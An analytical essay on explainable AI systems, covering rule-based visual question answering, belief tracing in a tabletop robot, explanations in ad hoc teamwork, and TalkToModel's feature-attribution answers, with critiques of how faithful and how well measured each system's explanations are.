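To answer "What is making this structure unstable?", the system has to reduce the question to something it can look for in the answer set. Riley and Sridharan describe the stages briefly. For s1 they would go roughly as follows, with an invented wording for the answer:

| Stage | Result for this question |
|---|---|
| Controlled vocabulary | every word is on the designers' list |
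| Parts of speech | "is making" is a verb, "structure" a noun, "unstable" an adjective |
| Question template | what is making this structure [stable / unstable]? |
| Literal | ¬stable(s1) |
| Search of the answer set | ¬stable(s1) is there, and so is block_displaced(s1) |
| Answer template | "One of the blocks is not well balanced on the block below." |

The simpler question "Is this structure unstable?" leads to the same literal, ¬stable(s1), but needs a yes or no rather than a reason, so the literal can't be the whole query. Riley and Sridharan add types of query and answer to the program's vocabulary, which lets it treat the two questions differently. They also add rules used only to help construct answers.

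The step from the answer set to the sentence is the least clear. Riley and Sridharan write that the system extracts the "relevant literals" and puts them into a template, but they don't define relevance. A designer could define it as the body of the rule that fired, which for s1 is the displaced block, or as everything the networks reported about the tower, in which case the answer would also mention its three blocks and wide base.

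Riley's thesis describes a simpler arrangement. When the rules had classified the picture, the user chose a question from a list, and the program received its number. Hand-written rules then matched labels and questions to numbered answers:

```
answer(101) ← class(50), question(1)
```

Class 50 is a parking sign, question 1 is "What is the sign's message?", and answer 101 is "parking available here". Some answers about towers also depend on the features. This method does no parsing and does not search for the rule that produced the label. Users could type their own questions only when the decision tree had classified the picture, and only with words from the preset vocabulary. These freer questions went to the recurrent network, the component whose answers are hardest to explain. The journal article came out ten months after the thesis and may describe a later version.

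Writing an answer for each combination makes it easy to handle a false presupposition. In one of Riley's examples, the system is asked what is making a tower unstable and replies, "nothing; it is stable".

### When no rule applies

A decision tree classifies a picture by testing one feature after another until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label. To choose each test, Riley and Sridharan use the Gini measure of how mixed a group of examples is. If a share p of the towers in a group is stable, the measure is:

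```
G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²
```

G is 0 if all the towers have the same label and 0.5 if they are evenly split. The algorithm splits the towers on the feature that most lowers the average G, weighted by group size, and stops when no feature lowers G much. Each leaf takes the majority label of its towers.

Riley prints part of a tree for towers, with the size of the majority at each leaf. For towers that don't lean, the leaves give these shares of stable towers:

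| Blocks | Narrow base | Wide base |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than 3 | 90% | 94% |
| 3 | 46% | 71% |
| 4 | 66% | 56% |
| 5 | 47% | 45% |

This part of the tree doesn't test for displaced blocks, so the shares may cover towers with and without them. The tree also includes upright pairs of blocks, which the printed rule should already have classified. Riley may have trained the tree on all the examples, as the thesis recommends when the rules leave none unclassified. If so, the rule that upright pairs are stable fails in roughly 6 to 10% of cases, and an answer based on it would sound too certain.

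The tests along a tower's path through the tree can explain its label, but the path can include tests that made no difference, as in the decision trees that Marques-Silva criticised. In this tree, all four leaves for towers of five blocks have the label "unstable". Having five blocks is therefore a sufficient reason for the label, but the path also tests whether the tower leans and whether its base is narrow or wide.

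For questions about a picture that the tree has classified, the system turns to a recurrent neural network, a type that processes a sequence such as the words of a question one at a time. Its inputs are the features, the tree's label and the question. For each possible answer i it computes a score zᵢ, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

```
p(answer i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)
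```

The journal article reports about 50 answer types. The thesis lists 50 possible answers for towers and 157 for signs. The network can only select from answers that the designers supplied, so its answer is always well formed, whether or not it is correct.

Riley trains this network on answers that depend on the picture's true label, even when the tree gave it a different one. Suppose the tree wrongly labels a tower stable, and the user asks what is making it stable. A perfectly trained network would reply that the tower is unstable. Riley regards this as an advantage, because the network can learn to compensate for mistakes that earlier components commonly make. This is useful to someone who wants to know about the tower, but nothing in the training rewards the network for reporting why the classifier chose its label.

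### Learning the missing rules

The decision tree can also supply new rules. Riley and Sridharan first collect the training examples that the program fails to classify or gets wrong, and train a tree on them. They then look for leaves where all the examples have the same label and there are enough of them, for instance 10% of the training examples. The path to such a leaf becomes a candidate rule. Their article gives two candidates for towers:

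```
¬stable(S) ← num_blocks(S,3), base(S,wide),   struc_type(S,lean)
¬stable(S) ← num_blocks(S,3), base(S,narrow), struc_type(S,lean)
```

These differ only in the base, so the base is irrelevant, and the two merge into one:

```
¬stable(S) ← num_blocks(S,3), struc_type(S,lean)
```

Next, Riley and Sridharan add the candidate to the program, test it on randomly chosen training examples that satisfy its conditions, and discard it if it leads to misclassifications. Finally, they remove any rule that is a more specific version of another.

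The trial is essential because the tree is trained partly on the program's errors, which are unrepresentative. Suppose the existing rule about upright pairs is right 94% of the time and wrong only about unstable pairs. A tree trained on those errors would get only unstable pairs as examples and could produce the rule that all upright pairs are unstable. That rule would fit every example at its leaf but be wrong about most upright pairs. Testing it on a random sample of upright pairs would reveal the problem.

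The published examples suggest that this check is not always enough, or that one of them contains a mistake. Riley's thesis also lists a learned rule for leaning three-block towers on a wide base that has the same conditions as the first candidate above but the opposite conclusion, that the towers are stable. The two rules can't both be right about most such towers, and the tree in the thesis supports neither, since it shows 50 to 54% of leaning three-block towers as stable. The rules may come from different trials with different training samples. An answer that cited either rule would look as authoritative as one that cited the rule about displaced blocks.

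To test the method, Riley and Sridharan deleted rules and tried to recover them. They randomly removed four of a program's eight rules about stability, and repeated this 30 times with between 100 and 2,000 training examples. For the signs, they removed a quarter of the rules and used up to 4,000 examples. The learned rules improved both the classification and the answers, and the differences were statistically significant. They deleted rules because, as Riley explains in the thesis, both collections were too simple for rule learning to make a difference to a complete program.

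### What the comparison measured

Riley and Sridharan compared their system with a baseline that used convolutional networks to process the pictures and a recurrent network to produce all the answers, without rules or a decision tree. They repeated the comparison 50 times with randomly chosen training sets of various sizes.

The baseline classified the towers at least as well, even with little training data, though its lead was not always statistically significant. Riley and Sridharan attribute this to tiny differences in the position of the blocks. A tower that stands and one that falls can look almost identical and have the same four features, so no rule about those features can tell them apart, but a network that works from the picture may be able to. On the traffic signs, the system with rules was more accurate than the baseline when training data was scarce, and it never did worse.

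The system with rules answered explanatory questions significantly better in both collections, and its lead was larger for the signs, which had 248 types of question, than for the towers, which had eight. It also trained in a few minutes instead of hours or days, because only 10 to 20% of the training examples reached its recurrent network.

An answer was accurate if it mentioned every attribute of the picture that was relevant to the question, and Riley, the lead author, decided which attributes were relevant. As described, this measure doesn't penalise irrelevant attributes, so an answer that lists every feature can't miss a relevant one. The measure also doesn't depend on which features the rules or the tree used, so an answer could get full marks and still be wrong about why the classifier chose the label.

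The designers had also written the rules that selected answers, while the baseline had to learn from examples which answers they wanted. The comparison is good evidence that hand-written rules reproduce the designers' preferred answers more reliably than a network with limited training data. Riley and Sridharan did not ask other users whether the answers were helpful, or test whether the answers were faithful to the classifier. Their published examples allow a small test of faithfulness.

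### Stable because of a narrow base?

In the journal article's main example, the program labels a tower stable, and the user asks what makes it stable. The reply is that the tower has "five blocks and a narrow base", stands straight and has no significant lean.

This may describe the tower accurately, since each item matches an output of the feature networks, but it is an odd list of reasons. Another of Riley and Sridharan's rules treats either a narrow base or a large number of blocks as a possible cause of instability, and most five-block towers in Riley's tree are unstable.

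Riley's thesis contains an explanation for a tower with the same four features, and it is much better. A separate component, which reads the answer set or the path through the tree, reports that the program classified the tower as stable because it was standing straight and all of its blocks were in place. This suggests that the rule behind the label was something like:

```
stable(S) ← ¬struc_type(S, lean), ¬block_displaced(S)
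```

Under that rule, the program would have given the same label to a tower with four blocks or a wide base. The reply in the journal article reports beliefs that the program did hold, but some of them did not affect the label.

Riley and Sridharan (2018), in *Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning and Deep Learning for Explainable Visual Question Answering*, also show a tower of three blocks that the decision tree labelled stable. The recurrent network's answer was that the tower had a small number of blocks, a wide base and good balance. Someone who read both this answer and the one about the tall tower would learn that a tower can be stable because its base is wide or because its base is narrow. A better template for the tall tower would use the word "despite", as in "The tower is stable despite its five blocks and narrow base, because it is upright and its blocks are in place." To fill in that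 template, the program would need a record of which features count for stability and which count against it.

### A sign recognised by its colour

The traffic sign in the journal article's example is a white triangle with a red border and a bumpy-road symbol. The rules could not classify it, but the decision tree could, using only the colours. The recurrent network then answered the question about the sign's message with "uneven surfaces ahead". When the user asked for an explanation, the system listed the shape, both colours, the bumpy-road symbol, and the absence of a background image, a secondary symbol and a cross.

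The tree classified the sign by its main colour alone, though a driver who read that list would naturally assume that the system had recognised the symbol. For what appears to be the same example, the thesis reports a path with a single test, "Is main colour white?", and the answer "true". Many other signs are white, but Riley explains that colour was enough here because the rules had already classified all the other white signs in the experiment, so the only white signs left for the tree were bumpy-road signs.

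The symbol may still have mattered indirectly. If this sign had carried a different symbol that one of the rules covered, the program would have labelled it without passing it to the tree. The mushroom's foul smell in the first section similarly affected the label by preventing a rule from applying. A full explanation would therefore include both the fact that no rule covered this combination of features and the fact that, among the training signs that no rule covered, the white ones were all bumpy-road signs. Riley's version comes close because it also includes the fact that the decision tree classified the sign.

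The message "uneven surfaces ahead" comes from the recurrent network, which received all the features as well as the label. The message may therefore depend on the symbol, the label or both, and neither the list of features nor the path through the tree shows which. The short reply combines outputs of the feature networks, a label from the tree and a sentence from the recurrent network, and the user can't tell which component is responsible for what.

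### Too many blocks, by elimination

The program can also explain instability by ruling out other causes. Riley and Sridharan give a rule that amounts to this:

```
many_blocks(S) ← ¬stable(S), ¬block_displaced(S),
                 ¬struc_type(S, lean), ¬base(S, narrow)
```

If an unstable tower has a wide base, no lean and no displaced block, the program labels it as having too many blocks, without checking how many there are. An unstable tower of three blocks could therefore get this label, although the recurrent network in the 2018 example described three as a small number.

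The narrow base and the colour of the sign came from a network's output, but many_blocks(S) did not. The program inferred it only after labelling the tower unstable. So an answer such as "it is unstable because it has too many blocks" would be backwards, because the supposed cause was inferred from the label. If a rule about the number of blocks had produced the label, the program could have used that rule directly in its answer.

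The inference also assumes, as the designers believed, that the four features include every cause of instability, but their own results count against this. They attributed the program's weaker performance to towers that differ only in shifts of position too small to change the features, and such a shift could just as well topple an upright tower with a wide base. Riley's tree gives the conclusion some general support, because the share of wide-based towers that are stable falls from 94% to 45% as the number of blocks rises. But nearly half of the five-block towers in that group are stable, so the number of blocks can't fully explain why the others fall.

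Riley and Sridharan seem to have become more cautious about this. In the 2018 version they wrote that in such a tower "any instability is because" there are too many blocks, but changed this to "potentially because" in the journal article. An answer template could be as cautious, for example "no other known cause was found, so there may be too many blocks".

A similar rule in the thesis for stable towers gives the answer "it has a small number of blocks" for a stable pair that has a narrow base, leans and has a displaced block. Presumably the small number is the only feature left to explain the stability, since everything else about the tower counts against it. However, another rule labels every tower with a displaced block unstable, so unless some negation signs are missing, the program should never give this answer.

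### Where the reasons run out

Even the best of these explanations ends at the feature networks, so a user who looks at the picture and disagrees with a network can't find out what misled it. MYCIN's explanations ended similarly, with "You said so", but the doctor could remember the test result and reconsider it.

Riley and Sridharan tried to keep doubtful features away from the rules. Each network assigns a probability to every possible value of its feature, and they used the highest probability as a measure of confidence. If any network's confidence was low (below 50% in the thesis), the picture went straight to the decision tree. This made no significant difference to the accuracy of the labels or the answers, which they thought was probably because the networks were mostly right. A confident mistake would still pass this check. If a network confidently missed a displaced block, the program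 could label the tower stable and explain that all of its blocks were in place. That explanation would correctly give the program's reason for the label, even though it was wrong about the tower.

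## A robot that traces its beliefs back to rules and observations

Riley and Sridharan's system put the "relevant literals" into its answers, but they didn't define relevance. Sridharan's next project defined a literal as relevant to a belief if it belongs to a chain of rules that leads to the belief. A program can find the chain by working backwards from the belief. Mota and Sridharan (2020) introduced this method, which they call belief tracing, in *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*. Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis (2021) described it more fully and ran a larger test in *Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*.

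The robot is a Baxter with two arms and a camera on each gripper. It works at a table with coloured cubes, a tennis ball, a pig, a pot and some fruit. It classifies objects as hidden or not hidden and stacks as stable or unstable, and it moves things on request. As in the earlier system, an answer set program first tries to supply the label, and if the rules fail, a convolutional network examines the relevant part of the picture. Image-processing software supplies literals about each object's size, shape and surface, and about relations such as "above" and "behind". The robot's beliefs are again the literals in an answer set, but most of them also have a time step because the robot changes the scene.

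### Four kinds of request

A person can speak or type to the robot. Software transcribes any speech, tags each word with its part of speech, and uses a lemma list to replace words with their base forms, such as "cubes" with "cube". It then looks up synonyms and antonyms in WordNet, a large database of English that groups words by meaning. For example, synonyms could turn "Why did you think the cubes were unsteady?" into a question about why the robot believed they were unstable. The rules contain only "stable" and its negation, so the software would then use the antonym link to convert "unstable" to the literal ¬stable.

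MYCIN's designers had to build their own dictionary of synonyms. WordNet makes that unnecessary, but it also lists meanings irrelevant to a tabletop, such as "block" in the sense of an obstruction. Mota and colleagues give no error rate for this stage, and their published algorithm starts with a question already expressed as a literal.

If the person has stated a goal, the robot plans how to achieve it. Otherwise the program treats the words as one of four requests:

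| Request | What the program retrieves |
|---|---|
| Describe the plan | the actions in the answer set, in order |
| Why action X at step I? | an obstacle to a later action that X removed |
| Why not action X at step I? | the conditions that ruled X out |
| Why belief Y at step I? | the rules and literals that support Y |

### Why is object 1 unstable?

Mota and colleagues illustrate the last kind of request with a large object, ob1, that rests on a small one, ob2. The robot has two rules that matter here (I have the same meaning throughout, the time step):

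```
¬stable(ob1, I)    ← small_base(ob1, I)

small_base(ob1, I) ← below(ob2, ob1, I),
                     size(ob2, small), size(ob1, big)
```

Belief tracing has four steps:

1. Find every rule whose head matches the belief.
2. Fill in the variables in each rule's body, and check whether the answer set supports the resulting literals.
3. For each rule that passes, add a branch to a tree, and store the rule and its supporting literals there.
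4. Treat those literals as the new beliefs to explain, and repeat until no more rules apply.

When someone asks "Why do you believe object ob1 is unstable?", the program starts from ¬stable(ob1, I) and finds the first rule. The rule's body requires a small base, and small_base(ob1, I) is in the answer set, so the program adds a branch. It then looks for rules that conclude small_base(ob1, I) and finds the second one. The answer set contains all three literals in that rule's body, and the example ends there with this tree:

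```
ob1 is unstable
  because  ob1 has a small base
             because  ob2 is below ob1
             and      ob2 is small
             and      ob1 is big
```

The robot replies that ob2 is below ob1, ob2 is small, and ob1 is big. It leaves out the small base and both rules, so the listener has to know that big things tend to fall off small ones. Most people know that about blocks, but the template would be less helpful in a field where the listener doesn't know the rules.

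MYCIN's history tree recorded the rules as MYCIN tried them. Mota and colleagues' program instead builds its tree from the finished answer set, so the tree shows which rules and literals justify the belief, but not the order in which the solver worked. This is reasonable for a logic program, because the program's meaning doesn't depend on how the solver searches.

The four steps don't cover some cases, such as a condition that holds because a literal is absent from the answer set. Elsewhere in their article, Mota and colleagues write the rule about large objects on small ones as a default, with the extra condition "not stable(A)". This condition holds when stable(A) is absent, so the next round of tracing has no literal to start from. The robot's answer would presumably omit the condition, and the listener wouldn't learn that the belief depends on the absence of an exception. The s(CASP)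 interpreter, by contrast, would construct a rule for the negated statement and prove it.

The robot also has rules that convert "above" into "below" and back again. In one of the published examples, it didn't pick up a purple cube because the purple cube was below a blue one. Part of the tree looks like this:

```
purple cube is below blue cube
  because  blue cube is above purple cube
             because  blue cube is on purple cube
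                        because  the robot put it there
             or because  purple cube is below blue cube
```

The last line is circular. Every positive literal in an answer set must have some support that does not depend on the literal itself, so a non-circular explanation always exists. Here, the explanation is that the robot had put the blue cube there. But the tracing program has to avoid the circular branch, and the four steps do not include a check for one.

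Tracing also can't explain a label that came from the convolutional network, because the program would have used a rule if one had supported that label. The robot can learn new rules from the pictures it passed to the network, and Mota and colleagues suggest that this helps people understand the network, since the robot and the network learn from the same examples. But the network may have relied on something else, as the imagined mushroom network relied on cap colour, so a learned rule is only a possible explanation of the network's labels.

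### Questions about actions

To explain why it picked up a blue cube, the robot looks at its next action, which was picking up a red cube. One of its rules forbids picking up anything that is below something else. The red cube was below the blue cube until the robot picked up the blue one, so the robot answers that it had to pick up the red cube, which was below the blue cube.

To answer "Why not?", the program looks for rules that forbid the action. For instance, the robot refuses to put a pitcher on a rubber duck because the duck has an irregular surface.

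Mota and colleagues give another example that doesn't fit this method. Asked why it didn't pick up the pig, the robot replies, "Because the pig is not related to the goal". Picking up the pig was possible but pointless, and their published algorithm retrieves only the conditions that make an action impossible. A later version of the system handles such cases by comparing the cost of the plan with and without the extra action.

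### What 800 questions measured

Mota and colleagues arranged 40 real scenes of five to seven objects and gave the robot five goals in each, which produced 200 plans. They asked four questions about each plan, 800 in total. The robot had to describe the plan, justify an action, explain why it had not taken a slightly different action, and justify a related belief. They asked another 800 questions about 40 simulated scenes.

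They scored the literals in each answer against a reference answer. If A is the set of literals in the robot's answer and R is the set in the reference, then:

```
precision = |A ∩ R| / |A|        recall = |A ∩ R| / |R|
```

Precision falls when the robot includes something that doesn't belong, and recall falls when it leaves out something that does. The comparison was between a robot that lacked some rules and one that had learned them. In the real scenes the results were:

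| Request | Recall, without → with learned rules | Precision, without → with learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Why belief Y? | 95.6% → 100% | 96.67% → 99.02% |
| Why X? | 66.75% → 95.25% | 76.29% → 95.25% |
| Why not X? | 64.04% → 100% | 96.61% → 96.55% |
| Describe the plan | 67.52% → 100% | 78.54% → 100% |

The simulated scenes gave a similar picture. For beliefs, precision rose from 92.73% to 98.44% and recall from 90.27% to 99.21%.

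The program describes a plan by reading the actions out of the answer set, so even a robot with missing rules should describe its own plan perfectly. In the row for plan descriptions, however, such a robot's precision was only 78.54%, presumably because the reference described the plan it should have made. Without the learned rules, 49% of its plans for real scenes were wrong. Similarly, a robot that faithfully reported its mistaken reasons for a belief could lose marks. The score therefore depends on both whether the robot knows the right rules and whether it reports the ones it used.

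The robot's answers to questions about its beliefs improved least because it already answered them well without the missing rules. These questions also had to relate to the preceding questions about actions, so many were probably about where an object was, and fewer about whether a stack was stable. The figures are better evidence about tracing in general than about explanations of the robot's classifications.

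Mota and colleagues say that the few remaining errors were extra literals in the answers. But extra literals lower precision, not recall, and recall for "Why X?" was also only 95.25%, so some of those answers must have left out something expected. Extra literals can arise because a robot with more rules finds more of the expected reasons but also some unexpected ones. In the smaller 2020 test, with 400 questions for each type of scene, using the learned rules raised recall for "Why not X?" in real scenes from 68.89% to 100% but lowered precision from 100% to 95.92%.

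The reference answers are a further limitation. Mota and colleagues produced them partly by hand and partly by automatically selecting relevant literals. If the automatic selection used the same criterion for relevance as the robot, its results would tend to match the robot's answers even where a person would have chosen differently.

None of this measures whether a listener understood the answer. If the reference for the unstable object consists of the three literals in the robot's reply, "Because it has a small base" would score zero for both precision and recall, though some people might prefer it. An answer with all the right literals would get full marks even if the listener couldn't tell which object was ob2.

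*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which concerns programs that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, includes a questionnaire for people who have seen an agent's behaviour with an explanation. They say whether the explanation is satisfying, whether it has enough detail, and whether they now know how the system works. Their answers record only what they think they have understood. To check whether they are right, a researcher could show them a new stack and ask what the robot would believe about it.

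### How much to say

An answer can be too long or too short for a particular listener even if every literal in it is correct. Sridharan and Meadows (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe three ways the level of detail can vary. Abstraction is the scale of the description. The robot can refer to rooms or to small cells within them, and to whole cups or to their handles. Specificity is the range of considerations the robot mentions. If asked why it took the longer corridor, it could mention only the crowds in the other one, or also its battery and the need to move safely. Verbosity is how completely the robot reports, from only the last action of a plan to every action with its preconditions and effects.

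The robot chooses a level of detail from cues in the request. "Very briefly tell me" lowers the verbosity, and "a more detailed description" leads to a finer scale. In one dialogue, a simulated robot says it moved to the study and picked up a large robotics book from the table. Asked for more detail, it says which cell of the study it moved to and that it picked up the book by its spine. In another dialogue, a robot that has baked biscuits first gives the colour and size of every bowl. Asked to be concise, it drops the adjectives, and when asked again, it reduces the recipe to five sentences.

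Mota and colleagues left it to future work to combine these ideas with belief tracing, but the tree for the unstable object already contains what several levels of verbosity would need. The wording of the first and last answers below is invented:

| Part of the tree | Answer |
|---|---|
| First branch only | "Because it has a small base." |
| Ends of the branches | "Because ob2 is below ob1, ob2 is small, and ob1 is big." |
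| Whole tree | "Because it has a small base: it is big, and the object below it is small." |

All three are faithful to the rules that support the belief, so the choice between them can depend entirely on the listener.

Sridharan and Meadows's program was less flexible than their theory. When someone asked for more detail, it increased specificity and verbosity together, so a person couldn't ask for more reasons in fewer words. In 10,000 simulated trials, every explanation was "reasonably accurate", but an explanation qualified if it included most of the objects and attributes in the reference. The trials showed that the program could produce detailed explanations quickly. Later studies would have to test whether people found the chosen level of detail helpful.

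### One proof out of several

The tree can contain more than one complete explanation. Suppose ob2 is a small object with an irregular surface. Under one of the robot's learned rules, anything on top of an irregular surface is unstable, so the tree contains two independent proofs that ob1 is unstable, one based on the sizes of the objects and the other on the surface of ob2.

The 2021 system picks one of these at random, so two people who ask the same question about the same stack could get different answers, both correct. But either answer could mislead someone who wants to fix the problem. If the robot mentions only the surface, the person might replace ob2 with a small cube and find that the robot still believes ob1 is unstable.

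*Answer me this* (Mota and Sridharan, 2021) changed the rule so that the robot gives the shortest explanation and chooses at random only when several are equally short. This makes the answers more consistent, but the user still doesn't learn that there was another reason. In the example, the robot would probably always mention the surface, because that proof needs fewer literals. The program has already built both branches, so it would be easy to add "and there is another reason" to the answer template.

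Neither way of choosing takes account of the contrast in a question. Suppose someone asks why ob1 is unstable when a similar stack nearby is stable. If both lower objects have irregular surfaces and an exception keeps the other stack standing, the surface alone doesn't explain the difference.

### When 90% becomes certain

Tracing usually ends at an observation or at one of the robot's own actions. When asked why it believed that a red cube was below a blue one, the robot says that it observed this at step zero. The observation came from software that estimates probabilities. If the probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9, the program adds the literal to the robot's beliefs as a certainty and does not keep the probability.

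This matters more when an answer depends on several observations, as the belief about ob1 depends on three. If each observation had a 0.9 probability of being correct and their errors were independent, the probability that all three were correct would be 0.9³, or about 73%. The robot would still say "because" without qualification, as if it were sure of all three.

Mota and colleagues report that the robot gets spatial relations wrong about 15% of the time. They don't say how many of those mistakes pass the threshold. If many do, the probabilities are too high, and a listener should trust the robot's observations less than the threshold suggests. *Answer me this* mentions no threshold for colour, shape and size. It says the program treats the most likely value as certain, although with three possible sizes, the most likely one could have a probability below one half.

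The program is partly protected against these errors because it can withdraw conclusions that new observations contradict, and because some of its rules are deliberately cautious. One rule stops a robot from putting an object down unless it believes the object is in its hand, so uncertainty about its grip prevents the action. But a mistake that nothing contradicts will stay in the answer set, and every explanation that relies on it will sound as certain as the others.

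A robot can keep the probability instead of discarding it. In one of Sridharan and Meadows's dialogues, someone asks how likely it is that a yellow bowl contains cocoa, and the robot replies that it is 95% sure there is none. If the tracing program stored such probabilities at the ends of its branches, the template could produce "because ob2 seems to be small".

### Asking a question back

In the examples so far, it was clear which object the person meant. But "Why did you put the cube on the table?" is ambiguous if the robot moved two cubes there at different times. The 2021 system would have needed a more exact question, while the robot in *Answer me this* asks a clarifying question.

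It chooses the question by applying three tests in order. It first prefers attributes that leave the fewest possible objects. Among the remaining questions, it prefers those that mention the fewest attributes, which are less likely to confuse people. If there is still a tie, it ranks the attributes by a weighted sum:

```
rank = α × (human preference) + β × (detection complexity)
```

Human preference reflects how readily people use the attribute to describe things. The other term concerns how hard the attribute is for the robot to detect. Despite the term's name, a high value must mean that detection is easy, since it raises the rank. In Mota and Sridharan's example, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, colour has a rank of 0.66, size 0.5 and shape 0.36.

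One scene contains a yellow duck, a yellow cylinder and a yellow block, all of medium size. When someone tells the robot to pick up the yellow object, asking about size would not help, so it asks about shape. For the question about the cube, the two candidates have similar sizes and shapes but different colours, so the robot asks, "What is the color of the cube?", and the person answers "Yellow". The robot can then explain that it had to put the yellow cylinder on the green cube, which was below the yellow cube.

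Belief tracing can help the robot narrow down which object a person means before it asks for clarification. If someone asks it to put a mug on "the yellow object", the robot looks for reasons it could not put the mug on each yellow object. It finds that the duck has an irregular surface and the cylinder is underneath something, so it asks whether the person means the block. This makes sense for a command, because people usually ask for things that are possible. It would work poorly for a question such as "Why didn't you put the mug on the yellow object?", because the person may well mean the duck.

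Mota and Sridharan tested the method on 200 simulated images, each with two to ten ambiguous objects. The robot typically needed one exchange to settle what the person meant, while a baseline that chose attributes at random needed at least two. The robot's final answers were also more accurate than the baseline's, and using belief tracing to narrow the possibilities improved accuracy further. Mota and Sridharan report the accuracy only in a graph.

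Random selection is a weak baseline. A robot that listed the candidates, as in "Do you mean the duck, the cylinder or the block?", would also need only one exchange, though the list could become tedious with ten objects. The result still shows that a well-chosen attribute can replace such a list.

This kind of question settles which object or time step the person has in mind, but not which alternative they are contrasting the action with. "Why did you put the yellow cube on the table?" could mean "rather than the red one" or "rather than on the pot", and the robot would answer without distinguishing between them. The same method could be extended to ask which contrast the person means, since the possible alternatives are the other objects and places in the robot's vocabulary.

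### Explaining a teammate

The group has since applied these methods to agents that work with teammates they have not met before. *Explanation and Knowledge Acquisition in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2024) tests explanations in two simulated team games, Fort Attack and Half Field Offense. *Explainable Reasoning and Learning in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2026) describes a newer version that helps a simulated person with household tasks such as making breakfast. It gives algorithms for four types of question, including what the person will do at a future step. The agent still traces a belief through rules, selects one rule if several support the belief, and puts the result into templates.

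They also use a language model, GPT-4o mini, to predict which household task will come next, but not to answer the questions. In the fuller account, *Collaborate and explain on-the-fly* (Dodampegama and Sridharan, 2026), the model also helps the agent learn rules from what people say. If someone says that an agent can't put a cake in the microwave because the door is closed, the model turns the sentence into a candidate rule, and the agent can later refine its knowledge through simulated trials. The agent could then cite this rule in an explanation, but tracing would not reveal that a language model had translated it from someone's remark.

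To test the explanations, Dodampegama and Sridharan posed 32 questions about steps in ten scenarios. Precision was 0.88 and recall 0.94 for questions about beliefs, and both were 1.00 for questions about the agent's own actions. The belief scores are lower than in the tabletop tests, but they come from a harder setting and far fewer questions, so they don't show that the method has got worse. A program again took the place of the person because, according to Dodampegama and Sridharan, running enough trials with a real human would have been infeasible.

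The agent now also has beliefs about what its teammate will do. It predicts this using small decision trees learned from 1,000 examples of past behaviour, and the predictions are right 85% of the time. Some of its answers make clear that these beliefs are predictions, which is better than stating them as facts. For example, when asked why it didn't look for a water glass, the agent says it predicted that the human would find the glass.

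Another answer gives a reason that is not among the trees' listed attributes. Asked why it thinks the human will pick up the glass, the agent says it predicts that the human "wants to bring the glass to the table". According to the algorithm, this explanation should come from the branches of the tree that produced the prediction. But the attributes that Dodampegama and Sridharan list for these trees are the human's last two actions and the objects involved, the human's position and orientation, the distances to the kitchen table and counter, and the number of objects on the table. None of them describes what the human wants. An answer faithful to the tree would have to mention something like the human's previous action or distance from the table.

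## TalkToModel and the replacement of its templates by a language model

When an agent predicts a teammate's next move with a small decision tree, a program can read the reason off the tree. Many classifiers are harder to read. A gradient-boosted model, for example, adds up the outputs of many small trees, so no single path accounts for a label. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that answers questions about such a classifier by giving it inputs and looking only at the probabilities it returns. The system, TalkToModel, works with any classifier of tabular data, in which each row is a person or thing and each column is a feature. Slack and colleagues tried it on records about diabetes, credit risk and reoffending.

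### Operations that combine

The templates in earlier systems mostly tied a pattern of question to one kind of query. TalkToModel instead has 24 operations that it can combine. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| filter | keeps only the rows that meet a condition |
| change | raises, lowers or sets the value of a feature |
| predict | runs the classifier on the rows |
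| explain | scores how much each feature mattered |
| important | finds where one feature ranks |
| topk | lists the k highest-ranking features |
| cfe | finds altered inputs that get another label |
| previous filter | reuses the condition from an earlier question |

A grammar defines the legal combinations. It works as a controlled vocabulary for the query rather than for the question. People can type what they like, and the parser has to turn it into terms the grammar contains. Feature names come from the dataset's columns, so if the only columns are age and income, a query can mention only those two features.

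The parser is T5, a language model that Slack and colleagues trained to translate questions into queries. They wrote 687 patterns with blanks, and a program filled the blanks with feature names and values to make between 20,000 and 40,000 training examples. While T5 writes a query, another program blocks any word that the grammar doesn't allow next. This guarantees that the query will run, but it may not match what the person meant. If someone asked about a subject the designers never considered, T5 would still produce a legal combination of operations.

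One of the published dialogues concerns diabetes predictions for people over thirty. The version below shortens the wording and adds a parse in the style of the printed examples:

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | How important is BMI for the predictions on the over-thirty group? |
| Parse | filter age greater than 30 and important bmi |
| Execution | keep the patients over 30, score all eight features for each, and average the rank of BMI |
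| Result | 2.86 (95% confidence interval 2.685 to 3.035) |
| Answer | For people over 30, BMI has an average rank of 2.86 out of 8, so it is highly important. |

The person then asks which two features are more important than BMI "for these people". The operation "previous filter" selects the people over thirty, and the answer lists glucose and the pedigree function, a score for family history. The grammar has no operation for "more important than", so the parse was presumably "previous filter and topk 2", which ignores the comparison with BMI. This makes no difference here because BMI ranks about third. If BMI ranked first in a group, the same query would list it as one of the two features more important than itself.

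When a user asks why one patient received a prediction, TalkToModel filters the data to that patient and runs "explain". If the user asks why the patient did *not* get another label, it runs "explain" for that label. If the user asks for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, it runs "cfe". So the wording of a question determines the kind of answer, as long as the system parses it correctly.

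### How much each feature mattered

The "explain" operation returns a feature attribution, which gives each feature of an input a score for how strongly it pushed the classifier towards a label. TalkToModel uses two methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many altered copies of the input and runs the classifier on them. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most, and uses each feature's weight as its score.

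SHAP starts from the average prediction and reveals the input's features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for how far the prediction moves when it appears. Because the credit depends on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. In symbols, the score of feature i is

```
φᵢ = Σ  [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]
```

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, d is the number of features, and v(S) is the average prediction when the features in S have the input's values.

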